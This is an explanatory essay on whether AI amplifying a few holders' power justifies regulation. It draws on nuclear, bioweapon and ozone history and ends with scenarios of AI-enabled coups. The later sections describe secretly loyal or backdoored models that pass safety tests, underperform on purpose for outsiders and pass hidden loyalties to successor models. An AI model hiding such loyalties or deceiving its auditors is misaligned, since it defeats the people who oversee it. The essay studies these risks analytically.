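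A check on the United States itself was harder to arrange. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic work. The United States would give up its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto over punishments. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own. Since then, fear of retaliation has provided much of the restraint that Baruch wanted from inspections. The first treaty to restrict nuclear tests came in 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima.

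No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is a better record than many people expected. This was partly luck. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps towards exploding. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by some accounts, one officer on a Soviet submarine talked his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

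Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack don't prove that the system is safe. If the risk had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through all of them without an attack would still have been about 44%. We can rule out a very high annual risk, but we can't tell from the record whether governments have been careful or have taken a serious risk and been lucky.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a rule may do little to restrain a government when nobody can check compliance. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits states from developing or stockpiling such weapons. It then expanded a secret programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials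 blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

The convention had no inspectors, and complaints went to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The secret came out because a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. Foreign inspectors never gained access to the main military laboratories.

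The United States had behaved better. President Nixon ended its offensive biological programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. This was real, voluntary restraint. It was also a fairly small sacrifice for a country that had thousands of nuclear weapons and little to gain from a weapon that poorer states could copy.

In the fourth case, a few chemical companies unintentionally gained power over the ozone layer by making chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, for fridges and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that these gases would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Producers disputed the science and resisted regulation for years, although the United States stopped most use in spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal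 Protocol to cut production. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out. The treaty came thirteen years after the first warning, when some damage had been done but most could still be avoided. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by around 2040.

Several things made this easier than controlling weapons. The largest producers could make money from substitutes. Countries that stayed out of the treaty faced trade restrictions, and poorer ones that joined got help with the cost. Violations could also be detected in air samples taken as far away as Hawaii, a method that could not have found a Soviet weapons laboratory. In 2018 scientists reported that one banned CFC was reaching the atmosphere in unexpected amounts. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

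### Character or institutions?

One reply to Acton is that institutions and incentives explain more of this than anyone's character does. The East India Company's directors answered to shareholders who wanted dividends, and its officials in Bengal had small salaries and enormous opportunities to enrich themselves. Most people in their position might have behaved much as they did. Conduct improved after Lord Cornwallis, governor-general from 1786, raised the administrators' salaries and banned them from trading on their own account, even though the company was still recruiting much the same kind of men.

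People often support this reply with the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners. The guards mistreated the prisoners so badly that he ended the planned fourteen-day experiment after six days. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* describes an interpretation in which the guards were doing what they thought was expected of them in a prison. It adds that the participants were a narrow group of young men, and that power does not corrupt everyone equally. The experiment is weak evidence either way, partly because Zimbardo's team had encouraged the guards to be tough.

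The historical cases are better evidence for the reply, but they don't make character irrelevant. A more obedient officer than Petrov might have passed the alarm on as real, and Pasechnik chose to leave. Individual character seems to matter most when formal checks have failed and someone inside has to refuse or speak up. That depends on the powerful needing many people to carry out their plans, and AI may reduce that need.

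The reply also supports the case for regulation more than it undermines it. If ordinary people abuse power when the incentives are bad and nobody can stop them, then keeping a few bad people out of important jobs isn't enough, and even a company or ministry full of decent staff needs outside checks. The historian Herbert Butterfield, whose criticism of Acton is in the online library Eliohs, noticed that Acton's maxim could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn him. If power corrupts whoever holds it, some of the blame belongs to the arrangement that left him unchecked.

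Governments have also handled great power badly, so they should not necessarily hold it instead of companies. Parliament restrained the East India Company, but the Soviet government itself broke the biological weapons treaty, and famines continued in India under Crown rule. A government can check a company only to the extent that it can find out what the company is doing, has reason to stop it, and has to answer to the people who would be harmed.

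On this record, people with great power have seldom restrained themselves for long when restraint required sacrifice and nobody else could detect or punish a breach. It is too broad to say that people are poor stewards of power, since Nixon gave up a weapon voluntarily and nuclear-armed governments have so far avoided a second nuclear war. But effective checks have usually come from outside the group that held the power, and often only after serious harm, such as a famine in Bengal, the destruction of two cities in Japan, and a hole in the ozone layer.

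## Does it follow that amplifying power with unregulated AI is dangerous?

Even if people have often misused great power, it doesn't follow that unregulated AI is dangerous. Telephones and electric motors also made powerful people more powerful, and few of us wish that their inventors had waited for a licence. The argument also needs premises about existing checks and irreversible harm. In full it runs:

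1. AI multiplies what the people who control it can do.
2. People with great power have often misused it.
3. Courts, regulators and other checks on power grew up around weaker tools.
4. Nobody can undo some of the harm that would result.
5. So it is unwise to deploy powerful AI without binding rules.

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, comes close to making this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that humanity will soon receive "almost unimaginable power", and that it is unclear whether our institutions "possess the maturity to wield it". This admission is striking because his company would hold a good deal of that power, but his worry doesn't prove that amplifying power with unregulated AI is dangerous.

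The list leaves out that AI multiplies good uses and defences as well as harmful ones. If a new tool doubled the abilities of burglars and locksmiths alike, there might be no more burglaries than before. The conclusion follows only if attack is easier than defence, the harm is irreversible, or the checks adapt too slowly. The evidence for these conditions is uneven.

### Is anything lopsided?

Attackers have the clearest advantage in biology. Amodei points out that a contagious pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. He also thinks we have been lucky that the people able to make a plague have rarely wanted to. Somebody who could make one today probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while the disturbed loner who might want to release one lacks the skill. An AI model that guided the loner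 through the work step by step, over weeks or months, would provide the expert's skill without the expert's reasons to hold back.

Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that its models were already helping substantially in several relevant areas, perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. This is the company's own rough estimate, and a very small chance would still be very small after doubling. When Amodei wrote, people had used language models in attacks, but not biological ones. He thinks the best objection to his view is that most disturbed people may not have the patience for months of laboratory work, and he thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes possible. He worries more about what could happen over a few years, with millions of users.

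Attack and defence are more evenly balanced in software. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note that automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws at a superhuman scale for years. These tools ended up mainly helping defenders, who can see far more of their own systems than an attacker can. But in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect another difficult transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at risk. Attackers may therefore have an advantage for a while, mostly over organisations that are slow to fix flaws.

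Irreversible harm is harder to establish, at least on the largest scale. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. To show that AI could cause extinction, someone would have to explain how a hazard arises, how it spreads, why nobody manages to stop it, and why no group of survivors recovers. Evidence for one of these steps isn't evidence for the others. People around the world live in very different circumstances, so some would probably adapt even to an enormous disaster.

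Nobody has established every step of the argument in the case of AI, but a less complete argument can still support regulation. A pandemic that killed a million people would be irreversible for them, even if civilisation recovered within a few years. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they have released it. A group that seized a government could dismantle the courts and elections that might otherwise have removed it.

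Slow checks have the best evidence of the three. In an example from Amodei, the American constitution probably allows the government to record every conversation in public places. This hardly mattered while nobody could listen to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. People would lose their privacy without any change in the law, because the difficulty of listening had protected it.

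Gene synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, are another example. Researchers at MIT ordered the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu from 38 providers, and 36 supplied it. When Amodei described the study, no federal rule required providers to screen orders. Part of the protection had been that few people knew what to do with the material.

Even people who oppose drastic measures agree that governments are slow. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that Washington had taken no concrete action on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety researchers, which both sides of the AI debate support. What nobody can say is how slow is too slow. Sienicki and Sienicki write the problem as a gap at time *t*:

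*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

*C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for the important capabilities of AI systems, and *C*<sub>control</sub> for the ability of companies and governments to understand and stop those systems, including through technical safeguards. If AI improves faster than control does, the gap between them widens. But neither quantity has an agreed unit, and the gap could be safe even as it widens or might already be dangerous even if it stays constant.

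### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The most general version of this worry applies to any technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way of putting one back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. We have not yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

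As an example of a black ball, Bostrom imagines that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists could not keep this secret for long, and no government could confiscate all the glass. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that would be over 8,000 attackers. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make, but nobody knew that before doing the physics.

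His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably detect and stop individuals who are preparing a terrible crime.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are involved.
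- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means an outcome at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade.

Bostrom treats cases with many potential attackers differently from cases with a few powerful ones. If almost anyone can cause a catastrophe, improving people's characters hardly helps. He suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because we have little idea whether a catastrophe would take one of them or thousands. If only a few governments have the power, the danger usually comes from their incentives. Ordinary leaders might launch a first strike because they fear the other side is about to. Better relations between even a few states could reduce that danger a great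 deal.

He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That seems right. Our survival so far is evidence about the technologies we have already discovered, but it is only weak evidence about those we haven't, and AI could speed up their discovery.

However, the hypothesis gives little support to ordinary regulation, because testing and reporting rules for AI companies would not save a world in which anybody could blow up a city. Bostrom concludes that preventing such attacks would take extremely effective policing, and he describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. It would cost around $140 a person each year, or less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that such a system could protect a despot from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology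 might never let anyone try an alternative. Using these measures to prevent unchecked power could therefore create more of it than any AI company has.

A more modest idea of his fits AI better. Even if every dangerous technology will arrive eventually, the order in which technologies arrive matters, so governments and researchers can try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up protections against them.

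### Is it safer to have few holders or many?

The figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that each holder of a powerful AI system has a 1% chance of seriously misusing it in any year, and that the holders act independently. With *N* holders, the chance of at least one serious misuse within *T* years is

*P* = 1 − 0.99<sup>*N* × *T*</sup>

With five holders, the chance is about 5% in one year and about 40% over ten years. With 500 holders, it is over 99% in the first year.

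This argument seems to favour keeping AI in a few hands only because it treats every misuse as equally bad. Suppose all the AI in the world could do $1 trillion of damage and is divided equally among its holders. Each of five holders could then do $200 billion of damage, while each of 500 could do $2 billion. If each holder has a 1% chance of misusing it in a given year, the expected loss is $10 billion a year either way. With 500 holders, there would be about five incidents a year, each small enough for governments and insurers to handle. With five holders, most decades would pass without an incident, but a single one would do $200 billion of damage, and whoever caused it might be too powerful to punish.

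Damage doesn't always shrink with the holder's share. For example, a pathogen spreads as well from a small laboratory as from a large one. If each of the 500 holders could do $200 billion of damage, the expected loss would be $1 trillion a year, a hundred times as much as with five holders.

Now let the other holders defend. Suppose that whenever one holder attacks, each of the others has a small chance of stopping it, again independently. The yearly chance of at least one successful attack then looks like this:

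| Chance that each other holder stops an attack | With 5 holders | With 500 holders |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 34% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 3.2% | almost 0% |

If each defender succeeds one time in a hundred, 500 holders of powerful AI are slightly safer than five, but if each succeeds half as often, 500 are about seven times as dangerous. So a small disagreement about how well defence works can reverse which policy is better. Amodei worries most about pathogens, while Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical examples come from software, and each side could be right about its own case.

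Limiting AI-amplified power to a small group doesn't by itself make it safe, and neither does spreading it widely. A small group is dangerous if one member can overpower the rest, and a large group is dangerous if one member can do harm that the rest can't prevent.

The independence assumption is probably false. Companies in a race may all cut corners at the same time. If the five holders always misused their systems in the same year, the yearly chance of any misuse would fall from 5% to 1%, but nobody would be left to defend against it. Defenders can also fail together. Amodei notes that AI systems across the industry share training methods and may all derive from very few base models. If 499 defenders ran copies of one model with the same blind spot, they would provide little more protection than one defender.

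Regulation is also partly an attempt to lower the 1% yearly chance of misuse. If a rule halved that chance for each holder, the ten-year risk from five undefended holders would fall from about 40% to 22%. With 500 undefended holders, the risk in a single year would still be 92%. Rules about conduct can therefore reduce the risk a lot when there are few holders, but when there are many, it matters more who gets access and how good the defences are.

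### The cost of waiting

A rule that delays a harmful use may also delay a cure. Amodei, who wants some regulation, has suggested that powerful AI could make economies grow by 10–20% a year. At 10%, an economy doubles in just over seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. He also expects enormous advances in biology and neuroscience. Deaths among people waiting for a treatment are as irreversible as deaths from an attack, so irreversible harm is a reason both for and against regulation.

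Suppose, again for illustration, that AI would help discover a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, and that a testing rule delays it by three months. The delay would lead to 25,000 deaths. To save as many lives on average, the rule would have to reduce the chance of an attack that kills five million people by half a percentage point. A good rule might do that, but Amodei himself warns of tests that waste time without making anyone safer.

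Governments have misjudged technologies before. The United States restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount.

On the other hand, a new medicine still has to go through human trials, and doctors have to learn to use it. These steps are often the bottleneck, in which case a three-month wait for a new AI model may delay patients by much less. The effect also depends on the rule. Requiring a company to tell a regulator what its internal agents are doing doesn't hinder a chemist, but tighter refusals can block her legitimate work, as OpenAI admits has happened to security researchers with GPT-6.2. Forgone benefits are therefore a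 serious objection to banning stronger models but a weak objection to requiring disclosure.

### AI as a normal technology

The same two researchers made a broader case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a year before their essay on government intervention. By "normal" they mean a tool that people can keep under control without drastic measures. A normal technology can still be important, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

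They argue partly that technology changes society slowly, even when inventions come quickly. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. If AI spreads like this, governments have time to see what goes wrong in areas such as medicine or transport and to write rules for it.

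Narayanan and Kapoor also think that models are the wrong place to impose restrictions. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. They argue that email filters, safer browsers and trained staff will stop more fraud than model refusals do, and that the place to intervene against biological weapons is where people buy the materials. They call this approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

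Nonproliferation worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent material, and Kapoor and Narayanan say in their 2026 essay that openly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. To contain AI's abilities, a government would have to license releases, restrict open-weight models and perhaps control what researchers may publish. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could then defeat these controls, leaving a society that had neglected its other defences exposed.

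Lastly, Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restricting AI would concentrate power further, which is their most difficult point for an argument that begins with the misuse of power. They would often rather make powerful AI more widely available. Rules may also favour large firms.

Slow adoption describes hospitals and factories well. It doesn't describe attackers, who need no committee's approval before they try something, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. It doesn't describe AI companies either. Anthropic put its agents to work on its own research without having to persuade a cautious customer. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that a system would have to prove itself in less critical work before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions, but unreleased models attacked Hugging Face even though no customer had trusted them with anything.

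*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that even if the effects of AI arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. The reply still accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct, partly because slowing down our defences while adversaries speed up their attacks would be foolish.

Resilience needs funding, and Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' record on it underwhelming. They blame a political system that struggles to pass laws, fund programmes and get agencies to cooperate. A plan to protect hospitals is no reason to worry less about a new model until someone has carried it out.

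They also leave military AI out of their 2025 analysis, which excludes some of the most powerful holders of AI. Downstream defence is harder to apply to a few companies and governments in any case. We know what an email filter is for, but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for citizens whose own government had the best AI and meant to use it against them.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not argue for leaving AI unregulated. They support transparency requirements and industry-specific rules, and want safety regulation wherever market forces fall short. They describe AI as an amplifier of existing instabilities, and list mass surveillance and the concentration of power among its systemic risks. A review in the online law journal Jotwell adds that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Many of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor favour, including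 screening DNA orders, would work best as binding rules.

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose "extraordinary" intervention, which they identify by three signs: the government acts on harm that it only anticipates, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and avoids the normal process, for example by emergency decree. The more of these signs an intervention shows, the stronger the justification they want for it. By this standard, a president would need overwhelming evidence to ban open-weight models by executive order, while a legislature would need much less to require companies to report on their internal systems.

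### Could the courts do it instead?

Others think existing law is enough. Hacking, fraud and murder are crimes whether or not the criminal uses AI. A company that has to pay for the damage it causes has a good reason to prevent it, and it knows its own systems better than a regulator does. Courts deal with harm that has already happened, so they don't delay useful products because of a mistaken prediction. Existing law may be enough for ordinary accidents.

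Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of self-driving cars, comparing Waymo, which was cautious and has the best safety results, with its more aggressive competitors. General Motors' Cruise was set to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But a big reason Cruise fell behind is that it lost its licence. The threat of losing a licence is regulation, and it created some of the pressure to be safe that liability is supposed to create.

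Liability works badly for very large harms because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million, so it has a financial reason to spend only a hundredth of what prevention would be worth to everyone else. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion, and requiring companies to buy insurance is itself a binding rule.

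Victims also have to know who harmed them. This is usually easy after a car crash but much harder with social media, whose harms researchers still dispute after years of study, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. It would be even harder with a model that outsiders didn't know existed. And some of what people fear from AI would give nobody a reason to sue. For example, a company that overtook all its competitors with a better model might have broken no law.

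Competition makes the problem worse, because precautions cost money. Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons, and for some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. Amodei worries that companies will drop such filters to save money, since nothing required the filters when he wrote. A company may decide they aren't worth the money if it expects to be sued only after an unlikely catastrophe, when it would be bankrupt anyway.

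### When the conclusion follows

The argument succeeds for some uses of AI and fails for others. It supports a binding rule when four conditions hold together:

- The system lets its holder do serious harm that would be much harder without it.
- Other people could not stop the harm, or repair it, in time.
- Liability, competition and voluntary promises leave the holder with too little reason to prevent it.
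- The rule would prevent more harm than it causes, and would not give its enforcers the same unchecked power.

AI help with contagious pathogens comes closest to meeting all four conditions. The harm could be enormous, defence is slow, and filters and DNA screening are cheap by comparison. Even here, we have to rely on estimates of how much the models help, and these come largely from the companies that make them.

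Cyberattacks meet the conditions less consistently, because defenders benefit from the same abilities. This is a stronger reason to give defenders early access and time to fix vulnerabilities than to withhold a model from everyone else permanently. An AI system that copies invoices into accounting software doesn't meet even the first condition, although the same model might if someone used it for a different task.

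The second condition is the difficult one for the concentration of power. Whether others could still stop a small group in time depends on how far AI can replace the soldiers, officials and employees who might refuse to help the group.

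## How could AI help a few people take control?

A president who orders troops to clear protesters from a square needs them to obey. He also needs officials to process his decrees, engineers to keep the power running, and enough other people to keep going to work. If AI could do all these jobs, he could govern without these people's cooperation.

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power illegitimately and relies on AI in place of human helpers. Nobody is known to have done this, so the argument that it could happen rests on how such a coup might work, based on what we know about past coups and on guesses about future AI. This reasoning can show what a small group would need, but we can't tell much from it about how likely the group is to succeed.

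### Why a plot needs people

Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought distinguishes two kinds of coup in AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). In a military coup, officers take over suddenly, and they need battalions to do it. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office gradually removes the courts, legislators and others who could stop him, as happened in Venezuela. He needs judges, police and civil servants to help him.

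Suppose, for illustration, that a plan needs 50 people, that each independently has a 90% chance of complying, and that a single refusal ruins it. The plan's chance of success is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. If AI does the work of 45 of them, the plan needs only five people and its chance of success rises to 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. That is over a hundred times higher, even though each person is no more willing to help.

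A real plot can succeed despite some refusals. If this one could still work with up to five of its 50 people refusing, it would succeed about 62% of the time. But someone who refuses may also warn a judge or a journalist, so a single refusal may be enough to stop it.

People also don't decide independently. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid killing each other and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. That is why plotters capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. Some call the senior commanders together, declare that everyone in the room supports the coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects. A tenth of an army can win this way if the rest stay in their barracks.

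The calculation changes if people decide whether to comply based on a shared expectation of who will win. Suppose that four times out of five the plotters look like winners and each person complies with probability 0.99, while the rest of the time each complies with probability 0.54. The average is still 0.9, but a plan that needs 50 people now succeeds about 48% of the time, and one that needs five succeeds about 77% of the time. Replacing people with AI still helps the plotters, but far less than before. This calculation fits the historical record better than the first one, since plotters carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010.

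In established democracies, soldiers expect each other to obey the constitution, and military coups are very rare. Soldiers ordered to join a coup would probably refuse together, so AI would help a plotter most by making them unnecessary.

Copies of one AI model behave much more alike than soldiers do, so thousands of copies would probably all obey an unlawful order or all refuse it. Automation therefore replaces many people's decisions about whether to obey with one decision about how to train the model. This could make a coup easier or harder, depending on who makes that decision and who can check it.

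Plotters also need people to cooperate after a coup. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana where the new rulers were so unpopular, and the country ran so badly, that they eventually handed back power. Strikes and non-cooperation work because a country can't function without the people who take part. A government whose AI systems ran the ports, the tax office and the power stations would have much less to fear from either.

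Armed forces have reasons to automate even if no one in them wants a coup. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects commanders to conclude that AI is faster and perhaps cheaper than human operators, and that not using it would be irresponsible. The paper also asks whether such systems would leave room for the human disobedience that has helped to prevent nuclear war. A military that automated Stanislav Petrov's job to respond faster might lose the judgement he used in 1983, when he decided that a warning of incoming US missiles was a false alarm.

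### Three risk factors

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the most detailed account of the danger, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). It identifies three developments that could let a small group take control without other people's support.

The most visible way is to build an AI workforce that is loyal only to the head of an institution. A leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but a developer could train AI systems to obey one person. The researchers don't expect this to happen by default, because armies and governments will face pressure to make their systems follow the law. They worry that leaders will push for obedience anyway, often just to get things done. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. In a war or a pandemic, a government might deploy the system before settling such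 questions.

One example is an army that buys robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The developer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first, so the robots will sometimes carry out an illegal order. Something similar could happen in an AI company if engineers asked for ethical limits on a research system and managers rejected those limits because they would slow the work. The system would then accept any instruction that wasn't plainly illegal.

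The next risk factor is secret loyalty. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model is secretly loyal when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed this. The simplest kind of secretly loyal model might respond to a code phrase with one fixed action. The most sophisticated kind would decide when and how to help that actor. This kind would be much more useful to a plotter, but also much harder to build.

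A secret loyalty could spread from one model to the next. If AI agents did most of a company's research, its chief executive could tell them to build the loyalty into their successor, which would build it into the model after that. By the time an army tested weapons that these models had designed, the loyalty might be several generations old. The army's testers might miss it if they had weaker AI than the company or no access to its training data.

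Researchers have already produced simple versions of AI that is secretly loyal to someone. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report an experiment in which Anthropic researchers used 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger) in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for someone across many settings, but may acquire them soon. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train trial versions of these loyalties into open-weight models, and auditors who can only question the model and read its answers fail to detect them.

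The same paper mentions a deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is closer to real life than a laboratory experiment, but it doesn't establish secret loyalty, which would require evidence that somebody intended the behavior. It suggests that a model can give one person's views special weight without its users knowing.

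The last risk factor is exclusive access to decisive capabilities, such as designing weapons, hacking or planning a political campaign better than any human expert. Forethought expects fewer organisations to have such access as costs rise, or if a government merges the leading companies into one project. Access could also narrow inside each company. As models become more dangerous, most employees may lose access to the unrestricted versions, while the chief executive can demand an exception. Once AI does the research, the company may not need the researchers who would otherwise have known what its best model could do.

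Obedient AI workers, secret loyalties and exclusive access to the best models make each other worse. A chief executive with obedient research agents can have them insert a secret loyalty into a model, and exclusive access to the best models makes that loyalty harder for outsiders to detect. A secretly loyal model could also perform badly on purpose for everyone except the person it serves. Outsiders might then believe they had the same model as that person, when only he could use its full abilities.

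### A route through a company

A company could take power in the following way, according to one of Forethought's scenarios:

1. AI agents take over most of the company's research and follow the chief executive's instructions.
2. He has them train a model that is secretly loyal to him and teach it to pass the safety tests.
3. That model helps to build its successors, and passes the loyalty on to them.
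4. The armed forces buy drones and robots that these models designed or that they control.
5. He orders the machines to seize the capital, and the remaining human commanders can't override him.

Davidson sees serious obstacles at the second and fourth steps. Even if today's tests miss the secret loyalty, someone could invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. Employees might also run their own tests, and the training records might reveal the plot. An army also won't hand all its robots to one chatbot. It will probably have hundreds of different systems, and contractors will check the designs, partly because they fear Chinese sabotage. The secretly loyal model would have to give its master control of all these systems without anyone noticing, which Davidson thinks may be impossible.

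In another Forethought scenario, no one has to deceive the army. A company automates its staff's work, invents years' worth of technology in months, and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny armed drones. This plan has fewer steps but requires far more capable technology, since AI would have to design the weapons and do all the physical work of making them.

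There is little precedent for this. Davidson's nearest example is the "banana republic", where a rich American fruit company helped to arrange a coup in a poor country. He knows of no modern arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to take over a state. Manufacturers have needed trained soldiers to operate the weapons, and armies have bought from several suppliers, so the suppliers would have had to collude. AI could remove both obstacles if it operated the weapons and one or two companies supplied most of the AI.

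### A route through a government

A head of state has less need for secrecy. Suppose tension with a rival power is rising and he proposes to replace many soldiers with robots. He argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief, and the commander-in-chief has always controlled missiles and drones. Opponents warn that he could use the robots for a coup, but he has enough support to win, and the army deploys them.

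A leader might use AI to take control so gradually that there may be no single day when everyone agrees a coup has taken place. He could ignore a court ruling, then send robots to disperse the protesters, an order human soldiers might have refused. He could dismiss officials who resist and give their work to AI, which would also let him monitor his opponents and prosecute them selectively. Davidson thinks such a leader would use as little force as possible, because it helps him if people still regard him as legitimate.

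This route needs less advanced technology than the company's, because the leader has legal authority and doesn't have to hide a loyalty. But he has to win a political fight in public. Legislators can refuse to pay for the robots, judges can rule against them, and officers can resign and explain why, though all of this is much harder once the robots arrive.

A takeover from within government is more plausible than one by a company, because elected leaders have become autocrats without AI, while no company has overthrown a modern democratic government. Davidson thinks the risk is greatest in countries such as China and Russia, whose leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power.

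### How much of this is possible now?

Forethought said in its April 2025 report that its scenarios depended on AI much more advanced than anything then available. It assumed systems that surpass the best human experts in the skills most useful for seizing power, and robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. Some of these capabilities now partly exist.

| What the scenarios assume | What exists in late 2026 |
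|---|---|
| Hacking beyond the best human experts | GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. No public test shows it taking over many military systems at once. |
| AI that does AI research without people | Anthropic rates Claude as leading 26% of its research and development, with people supervising. |
| Secret loyalties that auditors can't find | Trial versions in open-weight models escape auditors who can only question the model. |
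| Exceptional persuasion | Results from individual experiments, but no evidence that AI can win over a whole country. |
| Superhuman political and military strategy | No convincing public demonstration. |
| Robots that can fully replace soldiers | None. |

Davidson's evidence on persuasion includes a University of Zurich experiment in which AI wrote posts for a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. As he remembered it, the posts were about as persuasive as those of the top few percent of human contributors. The forum banned AI posing as people, and the interviewer, Daniel Filan, did not expect the researchers to publish the study. This makes it weak evidence, and changing a stranger's mind on Reddit is also very different from persuading an army.

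Davidson expected AI to take longer to become good at strategy than at programming or mathematics, because a computer can check a program in seconds, but nobody can rerun a political crisis to see whether a different plan would have worked better.

Governments use a lot of AI. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of American federal employees used it daily or several times a week. They also report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. But an official who drafts a memo with AI can still refuse to send it. The risk of a coup depends on how many decisions no longer need an official, and these figures don't measure that.

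Davidson, when asked for the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, said 10% but called the number "very made up". He reasoned partly that two of the necessary steps might each have a 40% chance, which gives 16% if they are independent. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher because there are several routes to a coup. His answer shows that an informed person takes the risk seriously, but it is too rough to treat as a measurement.

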